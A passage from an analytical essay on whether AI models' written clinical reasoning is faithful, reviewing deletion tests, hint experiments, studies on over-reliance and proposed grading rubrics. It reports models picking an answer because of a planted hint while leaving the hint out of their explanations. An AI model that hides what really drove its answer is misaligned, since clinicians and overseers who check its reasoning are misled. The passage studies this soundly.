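Another approach is to let the model list its reasons, then remove them from the case one at a time. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did this with six models and 150 exam questions. Removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time.

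In their worked example, a newborn girl whose mother had taken lithium early in the pregnancy had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone. Deleting the jaw and palate findings from the case did not change the answer, so the researchers counted them as reasons the model had cited but not used. Deleting the heart defect did change the answer, so they counted it as a real cause.

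The model had also cited DiGeorge syndrome itself and low parathyroid function, and both counted as real causes. But these are conclusions the model drew from the case, not findings in it, so it is unclear what the researchers could have deleted.

The example also shows why a changed answer does not prove faithfulness. When the researchers reworded this case without altering any facts, the model gave a different answer to one of the three new versions. If rewording alone can change the answer, a change after the heart defect is removed from the case might have little to do with the defect.

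An unchanged answer is just as hard to interpret, because other findings may be enough to support the diagnosis. If the findings in a case give odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of a disease, and one of them has a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds without that finding are still 200 to 1. The answer should stay the same, even though the finding contributed to it. If the odds were only 2 to 1, removing the same finding would reduce them to 0.4 to 1, and the answer should change.

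This could explain the paper's most surprising result, that 21.2% of the models' cited concepts passed the test when the models were right, compared with 39.8% when they were wrong. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and rationalize them afterward. But we would expect the same pattern from a careful diagnostician whose right answers usually rest on several strong findings and whose wrong answers rest on weak ones.

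The researchers also warn against trusting an answer because two models agree on it. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. However, when the researchers repeatedly asked the same model the same question, its own lists overlapped by only about 3% to 14%. The low overlap between models may therefore reflect how loosely models choose and word their reasons, rather than different routes to the answer.

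Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible*, ran a similar deletion test on the stronger models ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Blacking out the part of the question that corresponded to a reasoning step changed the answer for only about 10% of steps. The same objection applies, because these models had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly, and a model with several good reasons for an answer can still reach it without one of them.

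### When the experimenter knows the real cause

Nisbett and Wilson knew that position had affected the shoppers' choices, so they could tell that the shoppers' explanations were incomplete. Afolabi and colleagues gave themselves the same advantage by adding a hint to each of 100 exam questions, such as a statement that the correct answer was option B. When the hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%.

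Without hints, the models got only 8% to 14% of these questions wrong, so the hints must have caused most of the wrong answers. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hints in their explanations, while Claude mentioned them in 51% of cases.

This is the strongest evidence of unfaithfulness in the medical studies, because the explanations left out the main cause of the answer. It comes from capable models and does not depend on guessing which findings a model needed. But it may overstate how unfaithful explanations are in ordinary use. A person who read that the answer was B would probably choose B too and, when asked for an explanation, might think they were being asked for the medical argument. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests with hints can exaggerate unfaithfulness.

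A subtler cue had little effect. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three example questions whose correct answers were all in position B, then asked a question whose correct answer was in another position. The models chose B no more than 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned position, but position had almost no influence to report. Older models were more susceptible. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a similar cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations did not mention it either.

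In a hospital, the hint is likely to be the doctor's own suspicion, which can steer a model's answer without appearing among its reasons.

### Is an unfaithful argument still useful?

The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on how the mathematician thought of it. Similarly, a doctor can check a model's argument for a diagnosis without knowing whether that argument produced the answer. She can ask the patient about a claim that the pain travels to the back, and look up a claim that lung clots can raise troponin. If the model's statements are true and support the conclusion, she has a reason to act that doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

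The mountain sickness chain was useful because a careful reader could see that it discussed the wrong illness, whereas the answer alone, acetazolamide, would have given no reason to suspect a problem.

Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish between kinds of unfaithful chain. They consider a chain actively misleading if it hides a hint that determined the answer, but think one that leaves out a mental shortcut can still be useful if someone validates it. They recommend that people keep using chains to communicate with models and monitor them, but not treat a chain as an account of the model's computation without further tests. They estimate that 14 of 35 recent medical AI papers treated chains as such accounts to support their main claims. This figure is approximate because a language model classified the papers.

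The comparison with a proof is limited because a proof contains everything its conclusion needs, while an argument for a diagnosis can consist of true statements and still omit the fact that would overturn it. The resident's note had this flaw because it left out how the pain began. Such omissions are especially likely when an argument is written to support an existing answer.

The benefit also depends on readers checking the reasoning, and a fluent argument can discourage them from doing so. Braitsch and colleagues cite research in which AI explanations made health professionals more likely to rely too much on the AI.

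### Rubrics for what a model writes

If written reasoning is an argument to check, a rubric should score the argument and make no claim about how the model reached its answer. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) take this approach in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. Their rubric, which first appeared in September 2026, scores seven areas from 1 to 5: factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, use of timing, uncertainty, clinical safety and communication. A separate flag marks errors that could endanger the patient. They state that a score is not direct evidence of the model's internal reasoning, its general competence or any benefit to patients.

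The resident's note never mentions how the pain began, yet it could score 10 out of 10 on R-IDEA. The proposed rubric would give it 2 out of 5 for completeness, one element of the reasoning process, because that score applies when a response omits a critical component and the omission materially weakens or changes the conclusion. To recognize the omission, the grader would need a list, prepared by clinicians for this case, that includes the question about onset.

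Other rubrics reward the form of an argument more directly. *CLExEval* (2026) gives full marks for the differential only for a systematic evaluation of three to five alternatives. A model can easily learn to produce such a list for every patient, even when the diagnosis is obvious.

In their review of existing rubrics, revised in October 2026, Jiang and colleagues recommend scoring completeness separately from correctness, because an answer can cover every expected topic and still be wrong. They also want each item's importance to affect the score, so that good communication cannot make up for a missed emergency. In one study they cite, models responding to five difficult scenarios met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the ones most important for safety.

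The review also warns about using language models as graders. In a large audit of such graders, simple agreement rates were 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. The gap can be very large on a saturated rubric, where nearly all answers get full marks. If two graders each gave full marks to a random 95% of answers without reading them, they would agree about 90% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance would be about zero.

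Jiang and colleagues exclude faithfulness from the score. They propose testing it in a companion experiment by changing the evidence or the reasoning and observing the effect on the answer, but they add that a changed answer would not by itself prove faithfulness. No one has yet tested whether graders using the September rubric agree with one another or whether its scores predict anything useful.

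Because it relies on a list of criteria for each case, it is also open to hindsight bias unless the clinicians write the list before they learn the diagnosis.
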